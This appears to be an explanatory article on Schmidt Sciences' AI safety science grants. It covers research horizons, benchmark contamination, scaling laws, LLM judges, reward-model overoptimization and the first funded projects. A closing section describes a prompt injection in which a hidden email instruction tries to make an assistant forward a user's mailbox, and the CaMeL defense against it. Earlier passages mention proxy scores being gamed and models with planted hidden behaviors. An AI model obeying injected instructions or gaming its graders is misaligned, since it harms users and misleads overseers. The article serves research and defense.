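# Schmidt Sciences' AI safety science program and the time horizons of academic research

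## Schmidt Sciences and what a research horizon means

Schmidt Sciences is an American nonprofit that funds scientific research. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy founded it in 2024. One of its grant programs, now called Science of Trustworthy AI, supports researchers at universities and nonprofit institutes who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), especially how to test an AI system and rely on the result. Such research ranges from tests that a company could run next month to mathematics that may not be applied for a decade. The program is hard to place within that range, partly because "long-term research" can mean at least three things.

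### The organization

Eric and Wendy Schmidt wrote at the launch of Schmidt Sciences that it grew out of the science work of Schmidt Futures, their earlier venture. Legally, it is a charitable subsidiary of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs* list five centers: AI and advanced computing, astrophysics and space, biosciences, climate, and "science systems", which supports researchers across disciplines.

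The AI center, which the staff also call the AI Institute, divides its work into AI for science, the science of AI, and beneficial AI. Schmidt Sciences places the safety science program under the science of AI in a job advertisement, which describes that heading as covering work on understanding and controlling AI systems that companies have little commercial reason to do. The heading also covers AI2050, a fellowship scheme that began in 2022. AI2050 funds individuals working on subjects as different as chemistry and computer security, whereas the safety science program funds projects that answer questions in a safety research agenda. In its November 2025 round, AI2050 offered 28 fellows more than $18 million over three years (Schmidt Sciences, 2025).

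Stuart Feldman, a computer scientist, heads Schmidt Sciences as president and chief scientist. Mark Greaves, its executive director of AI and advanced computing, previously managed AI research programs for the US government at a national laboratory, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Mark Greaves*. Michael Belinsky, a director in the institute, led the program when it announced its first grants in February 2025. He had previously advised foundations and designed development finance, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Mike Belinsky*. James Fox, a senior science associate with an Oxford doctorate in technical AI safety, appears to lead the program now. The most recent evidence for this is an undated staff page, Schmidt Sciences' *James Fox*, which still uses the program's 2025 name, so he probably took over before the latest change of name.

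Schmidt Sciences' annual spending is hard to determine. Feldman, introducing Schmidt Sciences' *2025 Impact Report*, called it a snapshot rather than a full accounting, and he gave no annual total. Granted AI, a commercial database of grants, puts the parent fund's giving at $244.1 million in 2024, up from $37 million in 2020. Because this is a vendor's figure for the whole fund, it indicates at most the order of magnitude. Individual commitments are a firmer basis for comparison. Schmidt Sciences' *News and Updates* lists $45 million for research on the carbon cycle in October 2025 and $26 million for turning climate models into climate action in August 2026. The first round of AI safety grants came to $10 million, a modest sum for this funder.

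The program has had three names. Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE-AI* (2024), a draft agenda from September 2024, introduced it as Safety Assurance through Fundamental Science in Emerging AI. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects on 11 February 2025 under the name AI Safety Science. A call that spring covered the extra computation that some models use before they answer, and Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists 20 projects on that subject. In July 2025 Schmidt Sciences (2025) joined a coalition of governments and companies that planned to direct up to $20 million to similar work. By November the name was changing again. Mahesh (2025) calls the program Trustworthy AI in *Braver, Newer Science*, a set of the organization's slides. The first call for proposals under the current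 full name, Science of Trustworthy AI, ran from February to May 2026 and offered much larger grants. A joint call on interacting AI systems, worth up to $10 million, followed in June, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). Schmidt Sciences had promised to announce decisions on its own 2026 call that summer, but its list of announcements up to 1 October shows no awards from that call.

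### What the researchers test

Most of the program's grants concern language models. A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, which is a word or part of a word. Developers start with billions of arbitrary numbers inside the program and adjust them, using an enormous body of text, until the predictions improve. To write, the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Further training turns the program into an assistant that answers questions or, with access to other software, carries out tasks. Nobody writes the resulting behavior down as rules, so people have to test a model to learn what it will do with an unfamiliar request, because they can't look it up in the code.

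An evaluation is any procedure for measuring what an AI system can do or tends to do. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which allows people to compare models. Suppose a benchmark consists of 500 requests for help with a crime and its rule counts refusals. A model that refuses 485 of them scores 97 percent. That score alone doesn't establish whether the model would refuse a 501st request worded differently or made in the middle of a long conversation, or whether next year's version would behave the same way. Much of the program's funding goes to research on when such inferences are sound.

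Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Once the best models all score near the top, their scores no longer distinguish them. And if the questions appear in a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model has memorized the answers, a problem researchers call contamination.

### How an academic grant works

University scientists seldom have a standing budget for new projects, so they apply for grants. A funder publishes a call for proposals that sets out its research questions, the money available and a deadline. The applicant is a principal investigator, usually a professor, who is responsible to the funder for the science and the spending. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, paid from the grant, do much of the daily work. One of the program's awards went to Aylin Caliskan, co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington. She received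 $300,000 to study when language models, like people, reason toward a conclusion they already favor, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026).

The 2026 call opened on 18 February, according to Granted AI's listing, and closed on 17 May. Universities need part of that time for their own administration. University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences- Science of Trustworthy AI* gives 8 May as the deadline, nine days before the funder's, and sends applicants first to the office that assigns them a research administrator. In the peer review that follows, Schmidt Sciences' staff and outside reviewers judge each proposal on its fit with the agenda, rigor, likely impact, feasibility, team and cost. Decisions are due in summer, so at least four months pass between the publication of a question and the choice of who will work on it, and a professor might not start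 looking for a student until then.

Schmidt Sciences grants can be hard to win. AI at Work, a sister program on jobs, chose 19 researchers from more than 300 applicants, about 6 percent, with help from a panel that included the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor (Marine Technology News, *Schmidt Sciences Awards Over $3m to Study AI's Impact on Jobs*, 2026). Schmidt Sciences has not published the equivalent rate for the safety program, but it limits each principal investigator to two new proposals per call in a calendar year to avoid getting too many applications.

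Universities charge funders for indirect costs, which are the shared costs of laboratories, electricity, libraries and administration. US universities commonly negotiate rates above 50 percent of a project's direct costs with the federal government. Schmidt Sciences pays no indirect costs by default. When it makes an exception, as in the 2026 call, it caps them at 10 percent of the total award. From a $1 million grant, a university charging 50 percent on every direct cost would keep about $333,000 and leave $667,000 for research. Under the cap, at least $900,000 goes to the project, and the university has to cover the remaining overhead from other sources.

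### Three senses of "long-term"

A research horizon is how far in the future a piece of research is meant to be useful. (In AI, "long-horizon" also describes a task with many steps.) "Research horizon" can refer to three quantities that people tend to confuse.

*Grant length* is the months or years for which a project has funding. It is the easiest to observe because the funder states it in the call, and in 2026 it was one to three years. Schmidt Sciences also funds longer projects. *Schmidt Sciences Awards $33m for Global Freshwater Research*, in Marine Technology News, reports that it is giving four teams of freshwater researchers $33 million over five years. Grant length can also understate how long a line of work lasts, because academics fund it with successive grants. *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026) describes awards of $40,000 to $160,000 from a group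 of four universities whose stated aims include helping the winners compete for larger sums.

*Time to use* is how long a result takes to change how developers build, test or release AI systems. *Durability* is how long the result stays valid as new models replace the ones studied. Neither follows from the length of the grant.

In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a guarantee for image classifiers, programs that say what a picture shows. An attacker can often fool such a program with a change to the picture too small for a person to notice. Their method adds random noise to the picture many times over and takes the answer that the classifier gives most often. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the leading answer comes up with probability at least *p*, and every other answer with probability at most *q*, where *q* is smaller than *p*. Then no change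 to the picture of total size below

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*))

can alter the majority answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and size means ordinary Euclidean distance between the two pictures' pixel values. With σ = 0.5, *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, *R* is about 0.64.

The proof assumes nothing about the inside of the classifier, so it holds for one built in 2019 and for one that nobody has built yet. A proof like that can come out of a single year's funding. Others could apply it to existing classifiers at once, which gives it a short time to use as well as high durability. It is also narrow: it guarantees that the answer is stable and says nothing about whether the answer is right. Schmidt Sciences cited this work in 2024 as an example of the simple properties that researchers can guarantee, and added that complex safety properties remained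 out of reach. (Kolter later received one of the program's first grants.)

It is just as easy to find research that became outdated quickly. In 2018 Alex Wang and colleagues released GLUE, a benchmark of nine language-understanding tasks. Within about a year, models had surpassed its estimate of human performance, and mostly the same group released a harder replacement. If a team had spent five years of funding on a test like that, the test could have become obsolete before the final report was due.

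Schmidt Sciences has used the word "long-term" without saying which sense it means. In its February 2025 announcement, it promised support for long-term research and, a paragraph earlier, asked for concrete methods that people can implement. These goals are compatible if "long-term" refers mainly to durability. The stated aim would then be work that is usable soon and stays valid for a long time, on grants of ordinary academic length. Such work is hard to produce, and a funder cannot bring it about by making grants longer.

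### Near-term experiments and long-horizon theory

Debates about AI safety research often contrast near-term empirical work with long-horizon theoretical work. Near-term empirical work means experiments on existing models, with results that people can use within months or a few years. Long-horizon theoretical work means mathematical or conceptual research that may take many years to become usable. Each label combines a method with how soon the results can be used because the two usually go together, but the guarantee for image classifiers shows that they don't have to.

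Schmidt Sciences also funds Adam Gleave's AI2050 project, which is outside the AI safety science program and is a clear example of near-term empirical work. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety institute. According to FAR.AI's *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow*, his team plans to build models with sophisticated hidden behaviors and then develop tools that find and remove those behaviors. A developer could try such a tool on its own models as soon as it works. The tool's durability is much less certain, since a method that finds deliberately planted behavior may miss behavior that arises by accident or that a later model represents differently.

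SueYeon Chung, an assistant professor of physics and applied mathematics at Harvard, is working on a longer research horizon. She wants to identify the principles by which neural systems organize and transform information, and use them as a theoretical foundation for AI that people can interpret and that does what they intend. Harvard Gazette's *Aramont Fellowships give scientists freedom to concentrate on high-risk, high-reward research* (2026) describes the project, which is supported by a Harvard fund for risky early-career research. If she finds such general principles, they should still hold after every model now in use has been replaced. But the plan doesn't include a product or a date, and the work may produce nothing practical.

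How long a theory takes to become useful also depends on what other people build in the meantime. Researchers spent years on schemes for amplified oversight, in which a weaker supervisor, human or AI, judges the work of a stronger system, for instance by having two AI systems argue opposite sides. Schmidt Sciences observed in its 2026 agenda that most of this work had been theoretical, and that models were only now becoming capable enough for meaningful experiments. Because companies had built stronger models, a three-year grant could pay for experiments on a subject that used to belong with long-horizon theory.

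## The September 2024 agenda

The program's first agenda responded to problems with AI safety benchmarks. Researchers were publishing more and more of them, but Schmidt Sciences objected that their scientific basis was rarely clear and that new models soon outgrew them. The staff drew two themes from these objections. The first was how to base benchmarks on an understanding of how developers train AI systems and how the systems work. The second was how to keep testing methods from going out of date as the technology changes.

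The agenda has a basic category, made up of nine questions about testing, and an applied one. In the applied category, the program would fund new benchmarks for problems that keep language models out of industries such as education and healthcare, including inaccuracy, hate speech, deception and leaks of private information. The staff expected people building these benchmarks to run into difficulties that the basic researchers could then study.

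The agenda also acknowledges that "AI safety" has no settled definition and that there is no agreed list of properties to prove. This helps explain why so much of the agenda is about measurement. Researchers can study how to measure a property before anyone settles which properties matter most.

*Call for Proposals* (Jean-Charles, 2024) advertised the first round to American computer scientists on 31 October, eight days before the deadline. Applicants had to build on work they had already done. The call itself is now hard to find, and neither the notice nor the agenda gives a budget cap or grant length. Schmidt Sciences awarded $10 million to 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. Its next call, *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), offered up to $500,000 for 12 to 18 months, so the first grants were probably similar.

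### The nine questions

| Group | Question | What researchers would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Formal assurance | How to express confidence in a system as a number, and how to interpret it |
| Assurance | Benchmark quality | Which features of a benchmark let its scores predict later behavior, and where to set thresholds |
| Assurance | Contamination | How to detect test questions in training data, including reworded ones |
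| Generalizability | Transferability | Whether results from small or open models hold for larger and later ones |
| Generalizability | Multi-agent systems | What a proof about one agent implies about a group of them |
| Generalizability | Relative safety | Whether rankings of models against each other are useful |
| Testing frameworks | Agent environments | How to build a realistic setting in which an agent can do almost anything without harm |
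| Testing frameworks | Scoring by models | How to keep one model's grades of another neutral and accurate |
| Testing frameworks | Automated evaluation | Whether software can run the whole testing process |

An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other software. A proof about a single agent may not hold when that agent interacts with another. For example, two agents might each follow a rule never to send outsiders a file marked confidential. If the first copies a paragraph from such a file into an unmarked message to the second, the second can forward that message to outsiders without breaking its rule.

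To measure relative safety, a judge compares two models' answers and picks the better one. The Elo system, which comes from chess, turns many such comparisons into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of the time. But both could be unsafe, and the staff pointed out that each comparison yields a single bit of information about two very complex objects.

The staff cited earlier research as a starting point for several of the questions. The research they chose gives a fair idea of what they hoped the funding would produce.

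### Formal guarantees

The model for formal assurance was certified robustness, the guarantee for image classifiers introduced in the previous section. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used random noise to prove that no sufficiently small change to a picture could alter the classifier's answer.

The proof is easiest to follow with only two possible answers. Suppose a classifier answers "cat" for 99 percent of the noisy copies of a picture, with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5. An attacker now changes the picture by an amount δ. The noisy copies spread around a new center, but the old and new clouds of copies overlap, so the classifier can't have switched its answer on all of them. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier, of all those that answer "cat" 99 percent of the time before the attack, would lose the most votes.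 It is one that divides the pictures along a flat boundary at right angles to the change. For that worst case, the share of "cat" answers after the attack is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where *p* is the original share, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(*p*). Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the limit is about 1.16. A change of size 0.5 would leave at least 91 percent of the votes in place.

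The general formula in the previous section gives the same radius when the runner-up gets the remaining 1 percent: *R* = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the guarantee is tight. Someone who knows only these two shares cannot certify a larger radius, because some classifier with the same shares would fail just beyond *R*.

In practice nobody can compute the shares exactly for a neural network, so they have to be estimated from a sample. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, we can be 99.9 percent confident that *p* is at least 0.99993. With σ = 0.5, that certifies a radius of about 1.9, which is the most a sample of this size can certify at that confidence level, however stable the classifier is. The result is a specific property with a stated level of confidence, which is what the staff wanted from formal assurance.

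The guarantees for real photographs were modest. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the method gave a correct and certified answer for 49 percent of pictures at radius 0.5, 37 percent at radius 1 and 12 percent at radius 3. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to turn one black pixel white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps on a scale of 255. More noise increases the radius but obscures the picture, so ordinary accuracy fell from 67 percent at σ = 0.25 to 44 percent at σ = 1. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later attempts to certify regions of other shapes with other kinds of noise, and several negative results on the method.

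Certifying that a language model will not help with a crime is much harder. Applying the method to a filter that labels requests as harmful or harmless would first require a way to measure the distance between requests. If the distance were the number of changed words, deleting "not" would be a tiny change even though it reverses the meaning, and translating the request into French would be a huge change even though it preserves the meaning. A certificate for small changes would therefore cover misspellings but not the translation. It would also guarantee that the filter's label stays the same even when that label is wrong. When an agent works through a long task, each step depends on the previous one and the harm may occur in another system, so there may be no single label to vote on.

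Recent plans for formal guarantees have kept to systems that people can describe mathematically, which include power grids but not conversations with strangers. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 plan for a program at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, proposes wider use of neural certificates. A certificate is a mathematical object that may be hard to find but is easy to check, and its existence implies that a system has the desired property. The classic example is a quantity that always falls as a system moves, like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which proves that the system settles down. Ammann hopes to do something similar for neural networks that control power grids.

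### Contamination

Schmidt Sciences could point to a recent experiment on contamination. GSM8k is a benchmark of about 8,500 grade school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By 2024 the best models scored above 95 percent on it, and many researchers suspected some models had memorized the answers. Zhang, Da and colleagues tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) by commissioning a second benchmark, GSM1k, to the same specification and keeping it private. A model that had learned to do the arithmetic should do equally well on both.

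The comparison depends on the two tests being equally hard. Human writers produced 2,108 problems without help from language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the answers differed, leaving 1,419. A quality audit reduced these to 1,375. The new answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than those in the other test, and earlier research had found that language models struggle with larger numbers, so the team removed problems until the sizes matched, leaving 1,205.

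Zhang and colleagues then looked for remaining differences between the old and new problems. They showed 19 people sets of four old problems and one new one, and paid them for spotting the new one. The participants succeeded 21.83 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, which suggests that the new test was, if anything, slightly easier. Two older models, trained on data from before GSM8k existed, did about equally well on both tests.

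The worst of the newer models lost about 8 percentage points on the new test. A small gap for a single model is weak evidence, because with 1,205 questions and 70 percent accuracy the standard error is 1.3 points. The Phi and Mistral families provide better evidence, since they did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed hardly any loss. Even the models with large gaps could do some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

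To see whether memory explained the gaps, the team measured how readily each model would produce the text of GSM8k itself. For a text of *c* characters, broken into pieces *x*ᵢ, the measure is

(1/*c*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

the average log probability per character. Models that found the old test more probable tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper gives 0.36 in one place as the correlation and in others as its square.) That is a moderate relationship with some striking exceptions. One of the models with the largest gaps gave the old problems a fairly low probability. Another group of models had seen a few of the problems in training, according to its developers, and had almost no gap.

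Contamination can leave a benchmark score unchanged, and a score can be too high even when the training data contains no copied questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or chosen the version of a model that scored best on it. Software that searches training data for copied questions would not detect either practice. Schmidt Sciences later funded one project on the boundary between contamination and generalization and another that looks for signs of contamination inside a model.

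GSM1k could last about a year as a secret test. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish it by June 2025, or sooner if three independent open models reached 95 percent, and they had already sent the questions to several companies' servers to test those companies' models. The procedure for building a matched test, checking it on people and comparing the scores should outlast GSM1k and work for any benchmark whose questions people can still write and solve. Schmidt Sciences asked for methods of this sort in the second theme of its agenda.

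### From small models to large ones

University researchers can rarely train a large model, and they often can't look inside commercial ones. If results from small, open models carried over to large ones, they could do much of their work without doing either. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to quantities such as its size or the computation used to train it. Researchers normally fit one by training a series of models, which is expensive. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used about 100 models that were already public.

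Companies differ in how much ability they get out of the same amount of computation, so their models don't fall on one curve. Ruan's solution was to put an intermediate step between computation and performance. A few numbers summarize a model's general capability. Within a family of models these numbers rise with computation, at a rate that depends on the family, and performance on a harder task depends only on the capability. With a single capability number *S*, computation *C* and a family *f*, a simple version is

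*S* = *a*_f + *b*_f log *C*,

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β*S*)).

The second equation describes an S-shaped curve. If α = −6 and β = 2, models with capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 score about 2, 12, 50 and 88 percent. These scores all lie on one smooth curve, but someone who had tested only the first model might call the task impossible, and someone who saw the third might call its ability sudden. Ruan found that several abilities researchers had called emergent, because they seemed to appear abruptly in large models, followed curves like this and were predictable from smaller models. GPT-4's performance as an agent was also predictable from simpler benchmarks.

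Extrapolations from the flat end of such a curve are sensitive to small measurement errors, though. In the example, the weakest model's exact score is 1.8 percent. If a test measured it as 3 percent and measured the second model correctly, a curve through those two points would give the fourth model a score of 72 percent instead of 88. If the test measured the weakest model at 1 percent, the fourth model's score would be 96 percent. Contaminated benchmarks would add further error by making some model families look more capable than they are.

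Safety is harder to extrapolate than capability. A little extra training can change how often a model refuses harmful requests without affecting its arithmetic, so two models with the same *S* may behave quite differently. Schmidt Sciences wanted to know whether scaling laws could support confident predictions about safety criteria. Ruan's results make such predictions more plausible for dangerous abilities than for a model's tendency to use them. One of the first 27 projects aimed to build scaling laws that include the effects of safety training.

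Even capability has surprised people whose job is to anticipate it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), program director David Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He was comparing the models with his own expectations rather than a fitted curve, but he had planned a £59 million program around those expectations.

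### Models that grade other models

Evaluators can't read every answer in a large test, so they often have a language model do the grading. The UK AI Safety Institute's testing software, Inspect, supports this. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that strong models agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. The paper also described biases toward the answer shown first, longer answers and the judge's own writing.

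A high rate of agreement can hide such biases. Random errors by a judge would largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but errors that favor length add up, so a developer can raise a model's score by making it wordier. An evaluator can correct for the effect of order by presenting each pair in both orders. Length has no equally simple remedy, since a longer answer is sometimes better.

Judges also struggle when the right answer is hard to work out. *JudgeBench* (2024) gives a judge two answers, only one of which is correct. With a widely used set of instructions, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, picked the correct answer 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 51 to 75 percent by subject. Newer models are much better judges, but the models they grade have also become much better. *FairJudge* (2026) proposes a judge with less bias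 and more consistent verdicts, and lists robustness among the problems that remain open.

The more serious problem arises when developers use a judge's scores to improve a model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) studied this with reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough preference labels from people would have been too expensive, so the team used one reward model, the "gold" model, in their place. They trained other reward models on the gold model's labels and then optimized language models to score well on these imperfect proxies. The proxy scores kept rising, but the gold model's scores, which the process was meant to improve, rose at first and then fell.

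They fitted a formula to the gold score. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the language model's outputs have moved from where they started. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the proxy's scores by trial and error, as

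*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score reaches a maximum of about 1.36 at *d* = 2.7. At *d* = 7.4 it is back to zero, so all the training has brought no improvement by the standard that matters.

The team could see the peak in the experiment because it had the gold model. A developer who trains a model against an automated safety judge has only the proxy, whose scores keep improving well past the peak. Periodic human checks would help but add expense. The setup is artificial, since the gold model is a neural network and may be easier to imitate than people are.

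The basic pattern has held up in later work. The 2024 paper found the same rise and fall with training methods that don't use a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the standard. Another curve fitted those results nearly as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the shape. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. Four years after the original experiment, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for how the amount of preference data matters, which someone would need to decide how many human judgments to buy for a safety test.

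### What the program would not fund

Schmidt Sciences excluded five kinds of research from the 2024 program and promised to revisit the list. One was red-teaming, in which people or software attack a model to find its failures. The staff called it valuable engineering but did not consider it basic science. They left ethics, policy and governance to separate grants from Schmidt Sciences and other funders. They also excluded conventional formal verification, with an exception for certified robustness.

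The agenda also excluded new methods for making models safer, including better fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and techniques for removing dangerous knowledge. The staff expected the funded research to produce some of these methods anyway and thought such work would suit a later stage. Finally, without giving a reason, the agenda excluded catastrophic risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that copy themselves or acquire resources.

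There is a good argument for studying measurement before mitigation. A developer who tunes a safety method against a flawed test may make the model worse while its score improves, as the gold model's scores show. But companies were releasing models in the meantime, and an engineer with a promising way to make them safer had no obvious category to apply under. Schmidt Sciences seems to have recognized this problem quickly, because its spring 2025 call invited work on making reasoning models safer as well as on testing them.

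The exclusion of catastrophic risk is harder to reconcile with the rest of the agenda. In discussing benchmark quality, the staff complained that developers set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities by intuition, and cited as an example Anthropic's safety policy, whose thresholds mainly concern catastrophic risks. Researchers could study how to set a threshold in general, but the program would not fund tests of the capabilities for which companies were using thresholds.

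The 2024 program's methods were close to those of near-term empirical work, since almost every question calls for experiments on existing language models. The staff left urgent repairs and deep theories of alignment (how to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) to other funders. They wanted results that would apply to large classes of models and survive rapid technical change. Of the research they cited, only the theorem on image classifiers clearly meets that standard, and it covers the narrowest property.

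### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The staff gave two reasons for excluding conventional formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a written specification for every possible input. They doubted that it could yet establish any interesting safety property of the largest language models, and they expected ARIA to fund the subject through its Safeguarded AI program.

ARIA's original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, with a "gatekeeper" to check what it did. ARIA hoped that governments and companies would then agree to deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams working on quantitative guarantees. One of the Oxford teams wanted to use AI to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat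 pumps and batteries on the British power grid, a task operators had been unwilling to leave to AI without a guarantee.

The plan changed in November 2025. ARIA had been about to give £18 million to a single nonprofit to develop the machine learning for its system. Dalrymple concluded that ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the same abilities, and ARIA canceled the competition shortly before applications closed. Ammann, who now directs the program, says the money went to mathematical tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the program now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

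ARIA has since concentrated on computer security. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, its current call opened on 4 September 2026 and pays teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles. A separate group attacks each finished system. The program is due to end in late 2027. Ammann still wants to verify physical systems that contain neural networks, but ARIA is not focusing on proofs about the behavior of large language models, the subject Schmidt Sciences had left to it.

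ARIA's change of course shows how AI progress can make theoretical work usable sooner. Proofs about large programs used to take specialists years, and ARIA is now betting that AI agents can produce them fast enough for an eight-week cycle. The same progress made its £18 million machine learning project look redundant before it began.

The agency also funds much longer-term research. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists grants to Vanessa Kosoy, who is trying to build a mathematical theory of alignment from learning theory, and to Daniel Murfet, who applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to AI agents. Neither project would have fitted easily under any of the nine questions Schmidt Sciences asked in 2024.

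## The first 27 projects and their results

Schmidt Sciences named three of the recipients when it announced the program's first 27 projects in February 2025. Yoshua Bengio, at the Mila institute in Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for helping develop deep learning, the methods behind today's language models. Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and sits on OpenAI's board. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book critical of exaggerated claims about AI. Bengio and Narayanan have very different views of how dangerous AI is likely to become, but both have reason to want better tests.

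Granted AI lists the recipients of what appear to be 25 of the 27 projects. Princeton, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon lead three each. Five involve a European university, and all are based in North America or Europe.

Schmidt Sciences publishes the 27 titles without grouping them by method. The grouping in this table is the author's own, based mostly on the titles, and several projects would fit in two rows.

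| Type of work | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 5 | Why attacks transfer between models; conformal safety guarantees; formal verification of software; multi-agent safety as a dynamic game; the mechanics of moral decision-making in models |
| Measurement method | 9 | Combinations of learned skills as an upper bound on risk; language models as judges of agents; meta-analysis of model capabilities; signs of contamination inside a model; the boundary between contamination and generalization; automated stress testing; scaling laws that include safety training; agent reliability; benchmark design |
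| Test environment or benchmark | 8 | Deception and misinformation; long-term behavior of agents; cybersecurity; multi-agent test environments; software engineering agents; agents in an office; evolving groups of agents; agents that operate a computer |
| Defense | 5 | "Islands of trust" among agents; a guardrail toward a "Scientist AI"; prompt injection defenses; privacy among agents; removal of harmful capabilities |

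Seventeen of the 27 projects are about how to test AI systems, which is what the 2024 agenda asked for. The five projects in the theory row fit that label only loosely. Programmers already use formal verification on ordinary software, and none of the five titles refers to a general theory of how to make AI pursue its developers' goals. Twelve titles mention agents, although only two of the agenda's nine questions were mainly about them. Applicants evidently expected agents to matter more than the staff had.

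### Awards outside the 2024 scope

At least five of the awards seem to fund work that the agenda excluded. *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025) describes two of them, both at the University of Illinois. Kang is building benchmarks of how well AI agents carry out complex cyberattacks, a risk the program had said it would not address. Li is designing a virtual test environment with red-teaming software, and the agenda also excluded red-teaming. But her project includes a basic question about measurement, namely how much access to a model an evaluator needs for each kind of evaluation.

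The other three projects aim to make AI safer rather than to test it. One team will trace harmful capabilities across generations of models and remove them, though the agenda had excluded techniques for removing dangerous knowledge. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich is working on defenses against prompt injection. Bengio proposed guardrails that reduce risk instead of only detecting dangerous abilities, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Yoshua Bengio*.

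The award for formal verification of software is a milder case, because the staff's doubts had been about large language models. Proving that an ordinary program meets its specification is a different and much older problem. Such proofs may also become more useful as language models write more code, because they hold regardless of who or what wrote the code.

The first 27 projects are more practical than the agenda they were funded under. One possible reason is that Schmidt Sciences, which had promised to revisit its exclusions, did so when the proposals came in.

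### A defense against prompt injection

Prompt injection happens when an AI system follows instructions in text it reads, although its user never gave them. An assistant that reads email is an obvious target, since anyone can send it an email. Developers have trained models to tell instructions from data, and the models have improved but still make mistakes. Schmidt Sciences funded Tramèr to design guardrails and a formal programming framework for them.

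His team's system, CaMeL, divides the work between two language models. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in his last email. A planning model receives only this request and writes the steps: find the email, extract the document's name, look it up, and send it to Bob. A reading model then extracts the name from the email. If the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox to a stranger, only the reading model processes it, and that model can't send anything. The email could still cause the reading model to return the name of a confidential document, so the system also needs rules about who may receive which data.

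According to Schmidt Sciences, CaMeL stopped all known prompt injection attacks and could still do most of its intended tasks. That is the funder's own account, and "all known" is a weak assurance in computer security. But CaMeL's separation of planning from reading doesn't depend on a model's ability to recognize an attack, so it should work equally well with future models. The separation also has a lasting drawback, because an assistant that must plan before it reads will struggle with a request such as "do whatever this email asks."

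The team published CaMeL in March 2025, one month after Schmidt Sciences announced the award. Designing, building and testing such a system takes more than a month, so much of the work must have been done before the announcement. Tramèr says the funder's questions during the application had already helped him think about the problem, and the grant paid for researchers' time and computation. For a project like this, the time between award and first paper is a poor measure of how long the research took.

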